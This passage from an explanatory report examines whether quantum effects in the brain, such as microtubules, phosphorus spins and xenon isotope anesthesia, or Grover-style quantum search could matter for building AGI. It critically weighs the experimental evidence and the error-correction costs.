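They also object that Tegmark's formula contains √T, which implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, contrary to all experience with quantum devices. But *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) reports that this criticism involves a mistake about the temperature regime. The √T also comes from an assumption Tegmark made in favor of long-lived superpositions, that each nearby ion's position is as sharply defined as the uncertainty principle allows at that temperature. The positions of real ions in warm water are less sharply defined, which would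 make decoherence faster.

Another reply to Tegmark comes from the neuroscientist Michael Wiest, who points out in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) that the calculation assumes thermal equilibrium, a state living tissue reaches only in death. Cells keep supplying energy to their proteins, and lasers show that a steady supply of energy can maintain coherence at room temperature. However, a laser keeps many light waves in step, which is much easier than protecting an entangled state that carries information. Wiest mentions a later analysis that found the brain too cold for energy supply to produce useful quantum states, though that analysis modeled simple chains of molecules rather than tubes.

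Other critics are less concerned with exact decoherence times. In 2006, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp wrote in *Nature* that brains obey quantum mechanics, as everything does, but don't seem to exploit its special features. Abninder Litt and colleagues argued the same year that quantum effects have the wrong timing for neural information processing, and that they aren't needed to explain any psychological evidence. Quantum computation in the brain remains possible despite these objections, but its supporters need positive evidence for it. A longer estimated decoherence time isn't evidence that anything in the brain uses quantum coherence.

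### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

The most direct evidence would be a measurement of how long superpositions last in microtubules. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, argues for this measurement as a necessary first step before anyone addresses what the superpositions might do. Most existing experiments study tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and then glows.

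Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, measured how far energy absorbed by tryptophan travels. They assembled microtubules from purified tubulin in solution and attached a dye that draws energy away from excited tryptophan. The more dye there was, the sooner the tryptophan's glow faded. They calculated from the rate of fading that the energy typically spreads 6.6 nanometers in microtubules, compared with 4 nanometers in loose tubulin. The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance in microtubules to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometers, respectively. The researchers carried out each experiment three to five times.

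Their simulations, using a standard theory of energy transfer, had predicted only 1.1 to 1.5 nanometers. Ma and Wang interpret the difference as a sign that the energy moves coherently, like a wave. Kalra and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations. Some of the amino acids may be too close together for the standard theory's approximations to hold, and their electron clouds may overlap. The experiment didn't measure coherence, so its results can't be used to choose between these explanations.

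The 6.6-nanometer distance is also shorter than a single tubulin, while Orch OR requires entanglement across thousands of neurons. Hameroff and Penrose co-wrote the paper, but it says living things are unlikely to use tubulin's ability to collect light.

*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds. But the experiment tracked how long energy remained in tryptophan, and energy can stay in a molecule long after any superposition has lost the ability to produce interference.

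In a 2024 study, Nathan Babcock and colleagues looked for superradiance, in which many molecules act together and emit light faster than they would separately. They compared quantum yields, the share of absorbed photons that a material re-emits as light. Roeloffs and Tuszynski report that the yield at room temperature was 12.4% for isolated tryptophan and between 15.7% and 19.5% for microtubules. Superradiance would make the yield increase in larger structures. Echternach considers the result promising but lists whether the extra fluorescence is superradiance as an open question. He cites two other 2026 reviews on whether classical photophysics could explain such signals.

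Roeloffs and Tuszynski argue that superradiance could get around decoherence. A superradiant flash takes about 0.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while thermal disturbances take about 10, so a burst of quantum computation might finish before heat disrupts it. But the flash is only a computation if its timing or brightness depends on some input in a useful way, and the experiment didn't test for this. The experiment also gives little support to Orch OR's gravitational collapses, which even in the 2014 version take about 500,000 times as long as the flash.

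Both experiments used extracted proteins and ultraviolet light from an instrument. They tested how microtubules absorb, pass on and emit light, not whether microtubules perform quantum computation.

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which has worked with living neurons in culture, reported that microtubules resonate at many frequencies, from thousands to trillions of cycles per second, and that manipulating these resonances affects when neurons fire. If other laboratories confirm this, microtubules would have a larger role in the brain's signaling than most neuroscientists think. But bells and radio antennas resonate too, so resonance alone doesn't show that a microtubule is in a superposition.

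### Anesthetics and epothilone

Anesthetics matter to the theory because they remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's other activity intact. The potency of inhaled anesthetics closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, a pattern called the Meyer–Overton correlation. Half a dose of one anesthetic plus half a dose of another works like one full dose, even if the two affect a given ion channel very differently. Wiest infers that anesthetics probably share one main target and that microtubules are the best candidate. He cites computer models in which the way anesthetics bind to tubulin predicts their potency. He accepts that other targets contribute, since mice with nonfunctional receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

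If anesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, drugs that stabilize microtubules might delay anesthesia. Wiest's laboratory tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang et al., 2024). The researchers repeatedly exposed eight male rats to 4% isoflurane, before and after an injection of epothilone B. They recorded how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, meaning that it no longer turned over when placed on its back. The people measuring this didn't know which rats had received the drug.

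After the injection, seven of the eight rats took longer, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). The standardized effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.9. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

The main weakness is that all the sessions under the drug came after the control sessions, so the rats might have slowed down because they had grown used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain about 40 of the 69 seconds. They considered the estimate generous, because the rats had become slightly faster over the control sessions.

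Other results in the same paper make tolerance look more important. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of the delay. Four other rats that never received epothilone also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated anesthesia. After a break, they slowed by a further 4.5 seconds per day, the same rate as the rats on the drug. A control group on the same schedule, injected only with the solvent, would have helped to separate the effect of tolerance from that of the drug.

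The closest study to a replication tested a closely related drug and found the opposite effect. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave 12 mice epothilone D every day for two weeks and compared them with 12 mice given saline. The treated mice needed less isoflurane to lose the righting reflex. Half of them lost it at a concentration of 0.75%, compared with 0.97% for the saline group. Vinblastine, which breaks down microtubules, lowered this concentration by about the same amount. Paclitaxel, which stabilizes microtubules as epothilone D does, raised it slightly, from 0.98% to 1.05%.

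Ma and Wang write that this study "broadly replicated and extended" the rat result. But epothilone D made mice easier to anesthetize, while Orch OR's supporters had predicted that stabilizers would make animals harder to anesthetize. The studies differ in species, drug, dosing and outcome measure, so the mouse result doesn't strictly refute the rat result. Li and colleagues conclude that some drugs acting on microtubules raise sensitivity to isoflurane and others lower it, and they regard this as support for the idea that anesthetics act on microtubules.

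Evidence from people is also mixed. Khan and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer surgery in which patients who had received microtubule-stabilizing chemotherapy needed more opioid painkillers than other patients, but the amount of anesthetic didn't differ significantly.

Even a large, repeatable effect would show only that microtubules matter for anesthesia. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials to synapses, so a drug that affects them could change the brain's sensitivity to anesthesia without any lasting superposition. Khan and colleagues accept that classical theories of consciousness could accommodate their result, but object that isoflurane seems to weaken synapses through other proteins. Their objection makes the transport explanation less likely, but doesn't show that the effect is quantum.

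A better test would measure a specifically quantum signal. Ma and Wang propose giving several anesthetics at several doses and checking whether they suppress the signal in proportion to their potency. So far, only computer models have shown such a pattern.

### Looking for gravitational collapse

Physicists can test objective reduction without studying brains. In the physicist Lajos Diósi's version, the collapses randomly jostle particles, and jostled charges emit faint radiation. In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector deep inside the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. They found less radiation than the simplest form of Diósi's model predicts.

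The model is consistent with the test result only if the mass of each nucleus is treated as spread over a region much wider than the nucleus. This is awkward for Orch OR because Hagan and colleagues' count of tubulins assumes compact nuclei. Spreading out the mass lowers E_G, so a collapse would require more tubulins or more time. Penrose can reply that his proposal specifies when a collapse happens but not the random jostling, so it need not predict any radiation. The experiment would then not count against his proposal, but the proposal would still lack experimental support.

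Some of Orch OR's supporters seem willing to give up gravitational collapse. Jack Tuszynski, who co-wrote the 2002 reply to Tegmark, now writes with Roeloffs that the lack of experimental validation casts doubt on it. They propose instead that ordinary decoherence switches the brain between quantum and classical processing, which requires no new physics. But gravitational collapse is the only part of Orch OR that might be non-computable. Without it, the theory describes an ordinary quantum system, which a classical computer could simulate.

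### What quantum effects in neurons would have to do

Quantum mechanics explains why atoms bond and why molecules absorb particular colors of light. Quantum effects occur in every protein and in every transistor of an ordinary chip. Evidence that microtubules show quantum effects is therefore not by itself evidence that the brain is a quantum computer.

To compute with superpositions, a neuron would have to encode information in them and let them interact in a controlled way. Amplitudes would have to interfere to make useful results more likely before decoherence set in, and the results would have to influence the neuron's firing. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might support error correction, but they don't identify anything that would detect and repair the errors. None of the microtubule experiments has demonstrated a controlled operation on two tubulins.

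Quantum effects can also be biologically useful without performing any computation. A leading explanation of how birds sense the Earth's magnetic field involves the spins of electrons in pairs of molecules. Supporters of Orch OR often mention photosynthesis too. Experiments from 2007 onward seemed to show energy moving coherently through light-collecting proteins, but Echternach notes that researchers have since disputed this interpretation and attributed part of the signal to molecular vibrations.

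Wiest proposes some computational advantages for a quantum brain. Hopfield networks, a classical model of memory, can reliably store only about 15 or 20 patterns in 100 neurons, whereas a proposed quantum memory could in theory store exponentially more. He also cites a quantum model of how the eyes follow a moving target, which outperformed comparable classical algorithms. But he calls the evidence about memory circumstantial, and Hopfield networks are a poor guide to the limits of classical hardware. The much larger neural networks in today's chatbots run on ordinary chips and can recall facts about almost any subject.

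Another of Wiest's arguments is that people's judgments often fit the mathematics of quantum probability better than classical probability. For example, their answers to two questions can depend on which is asked first. Roeloffs and Tuszynski, who also find these models useful, acknowledge that the models' success doesn't require physical quantum processes in neurons. A classical computer can apply the same formulas.

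Orch OR's central claim is about why there is conscious experience at all, not about such abilities. Ma and Wang find the theory the most developed of the three quantum approaches they review, but conclude that none of the three convincingly meets their standards for physical feasibility, philosophical explanation and testability. They ask, for instance, which collapse would correspond to the redness of red, and why. A good answer might show that computers on ordinary chips have no experiences, but it wouldn't show that they can't do the work AGI requires.

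If Penrose were right that some human abilities depend on conscious understanding, AGI would need hardware that undergoes orchestrated gravitational collapses. Quantum computers would be an odd choice, because their designers try to prevent any collapse until the final measurement.

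## Nuclear spins and xenon: newer tests for quantum effects in the brain

Tegmark's decoherence times for the brain are short because the superpositions he considered involve electric charges, which interact with the surrounding ions. Some physicists have therefore turned to the spin of atomic nuclei, which ions barely affect. One experiment on mice suggests that nuclear spin can change how well an anesthetic works.

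### Why nuclear spins last longer

Many atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets because they have a property called spin. A nucleus with spin 1/2, the smallest nonzero value, is a natural qubit because measuring its spin direction gives one of only two results, up or down.

Electric fields can't turn a spin-1/2 nucleus. Magnetic fields can, but those of neighboring nuclei are very weak. For two hydrogen nuclei a nanometer apart in empty space, the magnetic energy between them is trillions of times smaller than the electric energy. In nuclei with larger spins, the charge can be slightly stretched or flattened, so uneven electric fields can turn them. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that these nuclei decohere faster as a result.

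This isolation is also a drawback, because a spin that interacts so weakly with ions has little effect on them. Anyone who thinks the brain computes with nuclear spins therefore has to explain how the results could make a neuron fire.

### Fisher's phosphorus qubits

The most detailed answer comes from the physicist Matthew Fisher. Among the elements with an essential role in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus commonly have spin-1/2 nuclei. Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, argues that phosphorus is the only suitable qubit, and that phosphate ions could carry it around the brain. His proposal has five steps:

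1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, which is two phosphates joined together, into separate ions. The reaction depends on the two phosphorus spins, and they come out entangled in a state called a singlet, with amplitude 0.707 for up-down and −0.707 for down-up.
2. Outside the cells, phosphates combine with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, Ca₉(PO₄)₆. If two entangled phosphates end up in different clusters, the clusters are entangled too.
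3. Neurons absorb the clusters when they take in membrane to recycle the small sacs that release neurotransmitter.
4. Inside a neuron, two clusters may bind to each other. Whether they do depends on their spins, so the binding acts as a measurement. The clusters then fall apart and release their calcium.
5. The calcium makes the neuron release more neurotransmitter, and the next neuron becomes more likely to fire. Neurons that hold entangled clusters would therefore fire in a correlated way.

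The clusters should disturb the phosphorus spins very little, because nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin. Fisher expected the clusters to protect the phosphorus spins for "very long times". *Posner qubits* (2018) cites an experiment in which a nuclear singlet lasted for more than an hour in a room-temperature solution, though not in a Posner molecule.

Later calculations for Posner molecules are less favorable. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) reports a newer estimate that entanglement between nuclei in two separate clusters decays in less than a second. The six phosphorus nuclei in each cluster disturb one another magnetically, so some researchers now prefer a smaller calcium phosphate cluster with only four. Posner molecules also may not naturally have the symmetry that Fisher's description of their combined spin requires.

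Even a tenth of a second would be about a trillion times longer than Tegmark's estimate for microtubules, and long enough for a neuron to fire many times. But Fisher's clusters also have to travel, and at their size they take a few seconds to drift a tenth of a millimeter through water. Entanglement that lasts less than a second could therefore link only neurons that are very close together. That would be a much smaller role than the brain-wide quantum processing that makes the proposal interesting.

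It is also unclear what the clusters could compute. Yunger Halpern and Crosson (2017), in *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition*, worked out which quantum operations the clusters could perform in principle. To make the problem manageable, they sometimes assumed complete control over the atoms and molecules, but nobody has identified anything in a neuron that provides such control.

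Fisher also helped test whether lithium-6 and lithium-7, two isotopes with different nuclear spins, affect hyperactive animals differently. Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. The two had different effects, but lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6, which might also have contributed to the difference. A heavier element would allow a better test because its isotopes differ less in relative mass.

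### Four isotopes of xenon

Xenon is an anesthetic that almost never reacts chemically. It has nine stable isotopes. Xenon-129 has nuclear spin 1/2, xenon-131 has spin 3/2, and the other seven have none. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) compared the two isotopes that have spin with two that don't.

The researchers randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups of 20, one for each xenon isotope. They tested the righting reflex by giving each mouse ten seconds to turn over from its back. Xenon is too weak to anesthetize mice easily at normal pressure, so all groups also breathed 0.5% isoflurane. They then estimated the ED50, the concentration of xenon at which half the mice fail to turn over, and calculated what it would be for xenon alone.

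| Isotope | Nuclear spin | ED50 with isoflurane | Calculated ED50 alone | Potency relative to xenon-132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% | 1 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% | 0.97 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% | 0.71 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% | 0.67 |

The mice needed about 45% more of the isotopes with spin, which corresponds to a loss of potency of about 30%. (Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, give the loss of potency itself as 45%.)

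This result would be surprising if it is real, because an anesthetic's effect normally depends on its electrons, which determine what it dissolves in and binds to. All four isotopes have the same electrons, and Li, Lu and colleagues calculated that these electrons respond equally to electric fields. Wang and Ozturk find that differences in the size of the nucleus would change the size of the atom by at most about one part in 10,000.

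Mass is a poor explanation too, although both isotopes with spin are lighter than both without. The ED50 falls by 7 percentage points between xenon-131 and xenon-132, whose masses differ by less than 1%. It changes by only 1 point between xenon-129 and xenon-131, and by 1 point between xenon-132 and xenon-134, though each of these pairs differs twice as much in mass. Xenon-130 would be a good further test because it has no spin but is lighter than xenon-131. If spin is what matters, it should be as potent as xenon-132.

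The statistics are harder to judge. If the ± figures in the isoflurane column are standard errors, the 7-point difference between xenon-131 and xenon-132 has an uncertainty of about 6 points and is weak evidence. If they describe variation between mice, the evidence is much stronger.

The calculated column also looks more precise than it should. Judging by the figures, isoflurane supplied nearly 80% of the anesthesia, so the calculated ED50 for xenon alone is more than four times the measured one. The uncertainty should grow by the same factor, from ±4 to nearly ±20 for xenon-132, but the published figure is still ±4.

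The isoflurane causes another problem because it competes with xenon for the same site on the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps neurons excite one another. Wang and Ozturk suggest that a little xenon might therefore make isoflurane less effective. But the calculation for xenon alone seems to assume that the two drugs' effects simply add together.

Li, Lu and colleagues propose that xenon with nuclear spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anesthetic effect. This proposal goes far beyond their data, because the experiment measured a reflex, and any process that weakened one isotope's effect on neurons would produce the same result.

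### Explanations that need no quantum computer

A group at the University of Calgary has proposed a more specific explanation, based on the mechanism that may let birds sense magnetic fields. When an electron moves from one molecule to another, it can leave each with an unpaired electron, forming a radical pair. The two electrons' spins are entangled at first, typically in a singlet state. Magnetic fields from nearby nuclei then make the pair switch back and forth between the singlet and another joint state, the triplet. Singlets and triplets react differently, so the nuclei influence how much of each chemical product forms.

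Only a xenon nucleus with spin adds a magnetic field of its own. In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (2021), Smith, Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues built a simple model of this process that reproduces the isotopes' relative potencies in mice. Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon, two of the model's developers, mention some independent support in *Magnetic field effects in biology* (2022). The biophysicist Luca Turin and colleagues had detected signals from electron spins in fruit flies under xenon, which fits the idea that xenon anesthesia involves moving electrons. But the developers built the model to reproduce a few numbers, so it is only a possible explanation of them.

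Wang and Ozturk object that light creates the radical pairs in birds, and the brain has no comparable source of light inside it. Nobody has found radical pairs at the sites where anesthetics act, and no known process leads from a small change in the pairs' reaction products to loss of consciousness. Wang and Ozturk also object that large-scale entanglement would decohere within the milliseconds that chemical signaling takes, but this doesn't apply to radical pairs. The entanglement in a radical pair involves only two electrons and needs to last only until the pair reacts, because the products remain afterward.

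Wang and Ozturk offer their own explanation, based on chirality. A molecule is chiral if it differs from its mirror image, as a left hand differs from a right hand, and most biological molecules exist in only one of the two forms. Electrons passing through such molecules tend to come out with their spins in a preferred direction. Wang and Ozturk suggest that this effect extends to nuclear spins, because nuclei and electrons are magnetically coupled. Xenon atoms with nuclear spin would then cross chiral membranes or proteins differently, and fewer would reach the site where they act.

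In their model, the energy difference ΔE between the two directions of the nuclear spin changes the rate of crossing by a factor of

α = exp(ΔE / 2kT)

With ΔE at 50 thousandths of an electronvolt, α is 2.55 at body temperature and the ED50 rises by about 50%, close to the result in mice. Below about 20 thousandths, the difference almost disappears. But the value of 50 comes from experiments on electrons. Magnetic energies between a nucleus and the electrons of its atom are usually less than a thousandth of that, so the model needs a much stronger effect on nuclei than has been justified.

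This explanation is easy to test. Wang and Ozturk propose dissolving natural xenon in oil and measuring whether the gas left above it has a different mix of isotopes. If they are right, researchers could find the isotope effect without studying a brain.

### Experience from superposition

Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, interprets the xenon result much more ambitiously. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms, whereas Penrose and Hameroff had proposed that it occurs when the superposition collapses. One of Neven's co-authors is Christof Koch, who had criticized quantum theories of the brain in 2006.

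They object to Penrose's version with a thought experiment about entangled qubits in different places. If measuring one qubit collapses the whole group and gives it an experience, then a person in one place could instantly cause experiences in another, and so send Morse code faster than light. But the message would get through only if the distant system could tell that it had an experience and report it.

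The new conjecture relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each possible outcome occurs in a separate branch of reality. Suppose three qubits start at 000 and enter a superposition of 100, 010 and 001. In each branch, the system experiences only one of these results. If the qubits change directly from 000 to 111, no superposition forms and there is no experience. Qubits have separate experiences unless they are entangled, in which case they share one. The researchers think this sharing could explain why a person sees a whole scene rather than disconnected colors and shapes.

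They acknowledge a difficulty, which is that whether a system is in superposition depends on how its state is described. For example, a qubit in state 0 is also an equal superposition of the two states that a Hadamard gate produces from 0 and 1. They suggest that a system's interactions with its surroundings determine which description counts.

A more serious difficulty is that superpositions form constantly in all matter, so the conjecture implies that rocks and ordinary computer chips have experiences too. Neven and colleagues accept that even very simple systems may have simple experiences. Their conjecture distinguishes brains from rocks only if brains contain large entangled states, and nobody has detected such states in brains.

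Neven and colleagues also suggest that superpositions provide free will. Activities that help an organism survive tend to feel good, and they argue that evolution couldn't have produced this match if behavior were predetermined, since feelings would then make no difference. But feelings could make a difference in a predetermined brain if they are part of what causes behavior. Choosing pleasant outcomes might also conflict with quantum mechanics, which fixes the probability of each outcome. They propose checking whether pleasant outcomes occur unusually often, but if choice changed those probabilities, the textbook theory they want to keep would be wrong.

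### From fruit flies to a brain linked to a quantum computer

The first planned experiments repeat the xenon comparison. Neven and colleagues stress the need for this because about two out of three biomedical experiments can't be reproduced. Researchers in Turin's laboratory plan to measure the pressure at which each isotope immobilizes fruit flies, which are cheap enough to test in large numbers. *Validation of Hyperbaric Pressure System with Xenon Anesthesia for Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) describes a low-cost way to do such tests, using a syringe as the pressure chamber and video analysis to measure the flies' recovery.

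A second group plans to test the isotopes on brain organoids, which are clumps of human neurons a few millimeters wide, grown from stem cells. Electrodes can record their activity in detail. Nobody knows whether organoids are conscious, so this experiment can test whether the isotopes affect neurons, but not directly whether they affect experience. Neven and Koch write in Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* that the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, where Koch is chief scientist, is paying for the work on flies and organoids.

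In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) mention "early (still unpublished)" data in which xenon isotopes again differ in potency. They give no numbers, so other researchers can't assess the result yet. No attempt to replicate the mouse experiment appears to have been published. Wang and Ozturk, writing in May 2026, still relied on the 2018 study and warned that every interpretation, including their own, depends on whether others can reproduce its results.

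The next step would be to connect two qubits only through a piece of biological material, such as a microtubule or an organoid. If the qubits became entangled, the material must have carried a quantum effect between them, so a purely classical description of the material would fail. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the material carries quantum effects in a living brain.

Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez claimed in 2022 that they may have witnessed entanglement in the brains of living people. Using a magnetic resonance scanner, they treated the hydrogen spins in the brain's water as known quantum systems and an unknown brain process as the link between them. They adjusted the scanner to suppress ordinary signals and found bursts of signal that followed the heartbeat and seemed to depend on conscious awareness.

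The inference from the signal to entanglement is weak. The type of signal they looked for, which involves pairs of spins, also occurs in plain water, and physicists can calculate it by treating the water as an ordinary magnet. The spins in a scanner are also almost randomly oriented, with only about one in 100,000 more pointing along the field than against it. Each heartbeat moves blood and tissue, which could disturb a sensitive measurement. Changes in breathing and circulation as people become drowsy could then produce an apparent link with awareness.

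The final experiment would entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer. If the conjecture is right, the person should report a richer experience while the link is on. Koch called this "total science fiction right now" in an Allen Institute article, and thinks it is unlikely to happen in his lifetime. The result would also be hard to interpret, because a device that interferes with the brain could cause strange experiences without any entanglement.

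### What an isotope effect would mean for AGI

If other laboratories confirm that xenon's potency depends on nuclear spin, theories of anesthesia will have to include spin. Spiropulu and Neven think theories of consciousness might have to as well. But the effect might arise before xenon reaches its target, as in Wang and Ozturk's model, and we would then learn nothing from it about how the brain produces thoughts or experiences.

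The radical-pair explanation wouldn't mean that AGI needs quantum computers either. Describing two electrons and one xenon-129 nucleus takes eight amplitudes, which any laptop can handle. A brain might contain billions of such pairs, but as long as they aren't entangled with each other, the work of simulating them grows only in proportion to their number. An AI system could also leave them out, unless they turned out to do something useful that ordinary software can't.

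If Fisher's proposal were true, a large network of entangled clusters might perform computations that no classical computer could reproduce in a reasonable time. Copying a human brain in detail might then require a quantum computer, but building a machine as capable as a person might not, because there could be other ways to do the same work. The xenon experiment doesn't test for such a network, since it doesn't involve phosphorus or show that any two spins are entangled.

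Neven and colleagues write that "Turing machines have become intelligent but may never become conscious" and that consciousness requires a quantum version of these machines. Since a classical computer can simulate a quantum one, they must mean that the simulation would behave the same way but lack the experience. This could matter a great deal for how people ought to treat AI systems. But it is not a reason to expect AGI to need quantum hardware, and they grant that ordinary computers are already intelligent.

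## Faster search: Grover's algorithm and its running costs

Even if AGI doesn't need quantum hardware, quantum computers might bring it sooner by speeding up work that ordinary computers already do. Much of AI amounts to search. A chess program looks for a good move, a coding system looks for a program that passes its tests, and a training run looks for network weights that give good answers. In 1996, the computer scientist Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that speeds up any search in which a computer can check candidates. The speedup is only quadratic, so its value depends on how long each step takes.

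### How the algorithm finds an answer

Suppose that exactly one of N candidates passes a check, and that the only way to learn anything about a candidate is to check it. A classical computer then needs about N/2 checks on average. Grover's algorithm starts by giving every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N, and then repeats two operations:

1. The quantum computer runs the check on the whole superposition, which reverses the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude. This takes one oracle query.
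2. It reflects every amplitude about the mean. An amplitude a becomes 2m − a, where m is the mean of all N amplitudes.

The sign flip alone doesn't change any probability. But it leaves the correct candidate's amplitude far below the mean, and the reflection then moves it far above. With four candidates, of which C is correct, the amplitudes change as follows:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
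| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the sign flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After the reflection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

A measurement now gives C every time, after a single query. A classical computer may need three checks.

Each round helps less when there are more candidates. A 20-bit password has about a million candidates, so every amplitude starts at 1/1,024. The first round raises the correct candidate's amplitude to about 3/1,024 and the second to about 5/1,024. After k rounds, the amplitude is sin((2k + 1)θ), where θ is the angle whose sine is 1/√N and N is the number of candidates. It comes closest to 1 after about (π/4)√N rounds, which is 804 for the password, while a classical computer needs about 524,000 checks on average. The user has to stop then, because another 804 rounds would bring the amplitude back to almost zero.

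No quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better at this task, a result that Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, credit to Charles Bennett and three co-authors. Roughly, the squared amplitudes in any query add up to 1, so a typical candidate has an amplitude of at most about 1/√N. Changing whether that candidate passes the check therefore changes the quantum state by at most about 2/√N per query, so it takes on the order of √N queries before the final state depends noticeably on which candidate is correct. Christof Zalka later proved that even the factor of π/4 cannot be improved.

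### When quantum search overtakes a classical cluster

Each quantum query takes much longer than a classical check. As an illustration, assume that a classical cluster runs a million checks in parallel at one nanosecond each, and that a single quantum computer takes 10 milliseconds per query. The times in seconds for N candidates are then

classical: N × 10⁻¹⁵

quantum: (π/4)√N × 10⁻²

These are equal when N is about 6 × 10²⁵, and both searches then take about 2,000 years. The cluster wins any shorter race. (This assumes that the cluster checks every candidate. If it stops as soon as it finds the right one, the crossover comes after about 3,900 years.)

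The crossover time is proportional to the square of the quantum query time. Quantum hardware that ran queries ten times as fast would reduce the crossover time from 2,000 years to 20, and hardware that ran them a thousand times as fast would reduce it to 17 hours.

Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding classical ones. If 100 quantum computers split the candidates, each searches N/100 of them and needs a tenth as many queries, so the search is only ten times as fast. The amplitude of the right answer has to build up round by round within one machine, and each of the 100 machines has to start from the beginning. Zalka proved that no other way of dividing the work does better. For the search with 6 × 10²⁵ candidates, a million quantum computers would take two years instead of 2,000. Making the classical cluster a million times larger would cut its time to 17 hours.

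A million quantum computers could still beat the original cluster on searches that take longer than 17 hours. But each would need its own error correction, which makes the queries slow and expensive.

### What error correction costs

In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimated how long a query would take on an early fault-tolerant quantum computer. They assumed the machine would use the surface code, which arranges physical qubits on a flat grid. The bottleneck in such a machine is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1 and performs most of the ordinary logic in a query. They estimated that each Toffoli gate would take 170 microseconds, whereas a classical chip performs a comparable operation in less than a nanosecond.

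Engineers can't do without the slow gates. *Magic in Grover's Algorithm and the Role of Oracle Synthesis* (2026) studies magic, a measure of how far a quantum state is from a family of states that classical computers can simulate efficiently. The surface code's fast gates produce only states from that family, so a quantum computer using only these gates would be no faster than an ordinary one.

Babbush and colleagues considered two cases. In the minimal case, a query uses only 100 Toffoli gates and takes 17 milliseconds, while a classical processor core does the same check in 33 nanoseconds. Few interesting checks are that simple. The second case is more realistic and uses simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes random changes and accepts those that worsen the solution less and less often. For a standard problem with 512 interacting magnets, one step takes 440 milliseconds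 on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core.

For a quadratic speedup, they calculated the crossover time as

T = t_Q² S / t_C

where t_Q and t_C are the quantum and classical times per step and S is the classical speedup from using many processors at once.

| Quantum speedup | Classical parallel speedup S | Minimal check | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
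| Quadratic | 1,000 | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1 million | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1 million | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1 million | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The rows for parallel classical processing are the relevant ones, because most problems with a quadratic quantum speedup are easy to divide among classical processors, and error decoding alone may require thousands of processor cores for the quantum computer. The calculation also assumes that a classical computer would need at least until the crossover to solve the problem. For annealing on a single core, this means 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, but most 512-magnet problems need far fewer.

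The last two rows show the reason for the paper's title. With a quartic speedup, the classical method needs the fourth power of the number of steps the quantum method needs, which is enough for the quantum computer to make up for its slow gates within hours.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) assumes better quantum hardware and reaches the same conclusion. Its hypothetical quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, performs a gate in 10 microseconds and can connect any qubit to any other. The paper compares this machine with one custom classical chip that has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, a graphics chip from 2020. The classical chip still performs over ten billion times as many operations per second.

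They then asked how complicated a check can be if a quadratic speedup is to give the quantum computer an advantage within two weeks. The limit is 68 elementary logic operations, too few for any useful check. (This limit requires about ten times the 235,000 operations per second listed in their table for the quantum computer. Their other assumptions also imply the higher rate.) A check with just one 16-bit multiplication would delay the advantage to about two months. With a quartic speedup, the check could include 2.8 million multiplications.

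Hoefler and colleagues assumed that the classical chip can divide each check into many operations that run at the same time. If every operation had to wait for the previous one, the quantum computer could still have an advantage with a few thousand multiplications per check, but they call this case extremely unrealistic.

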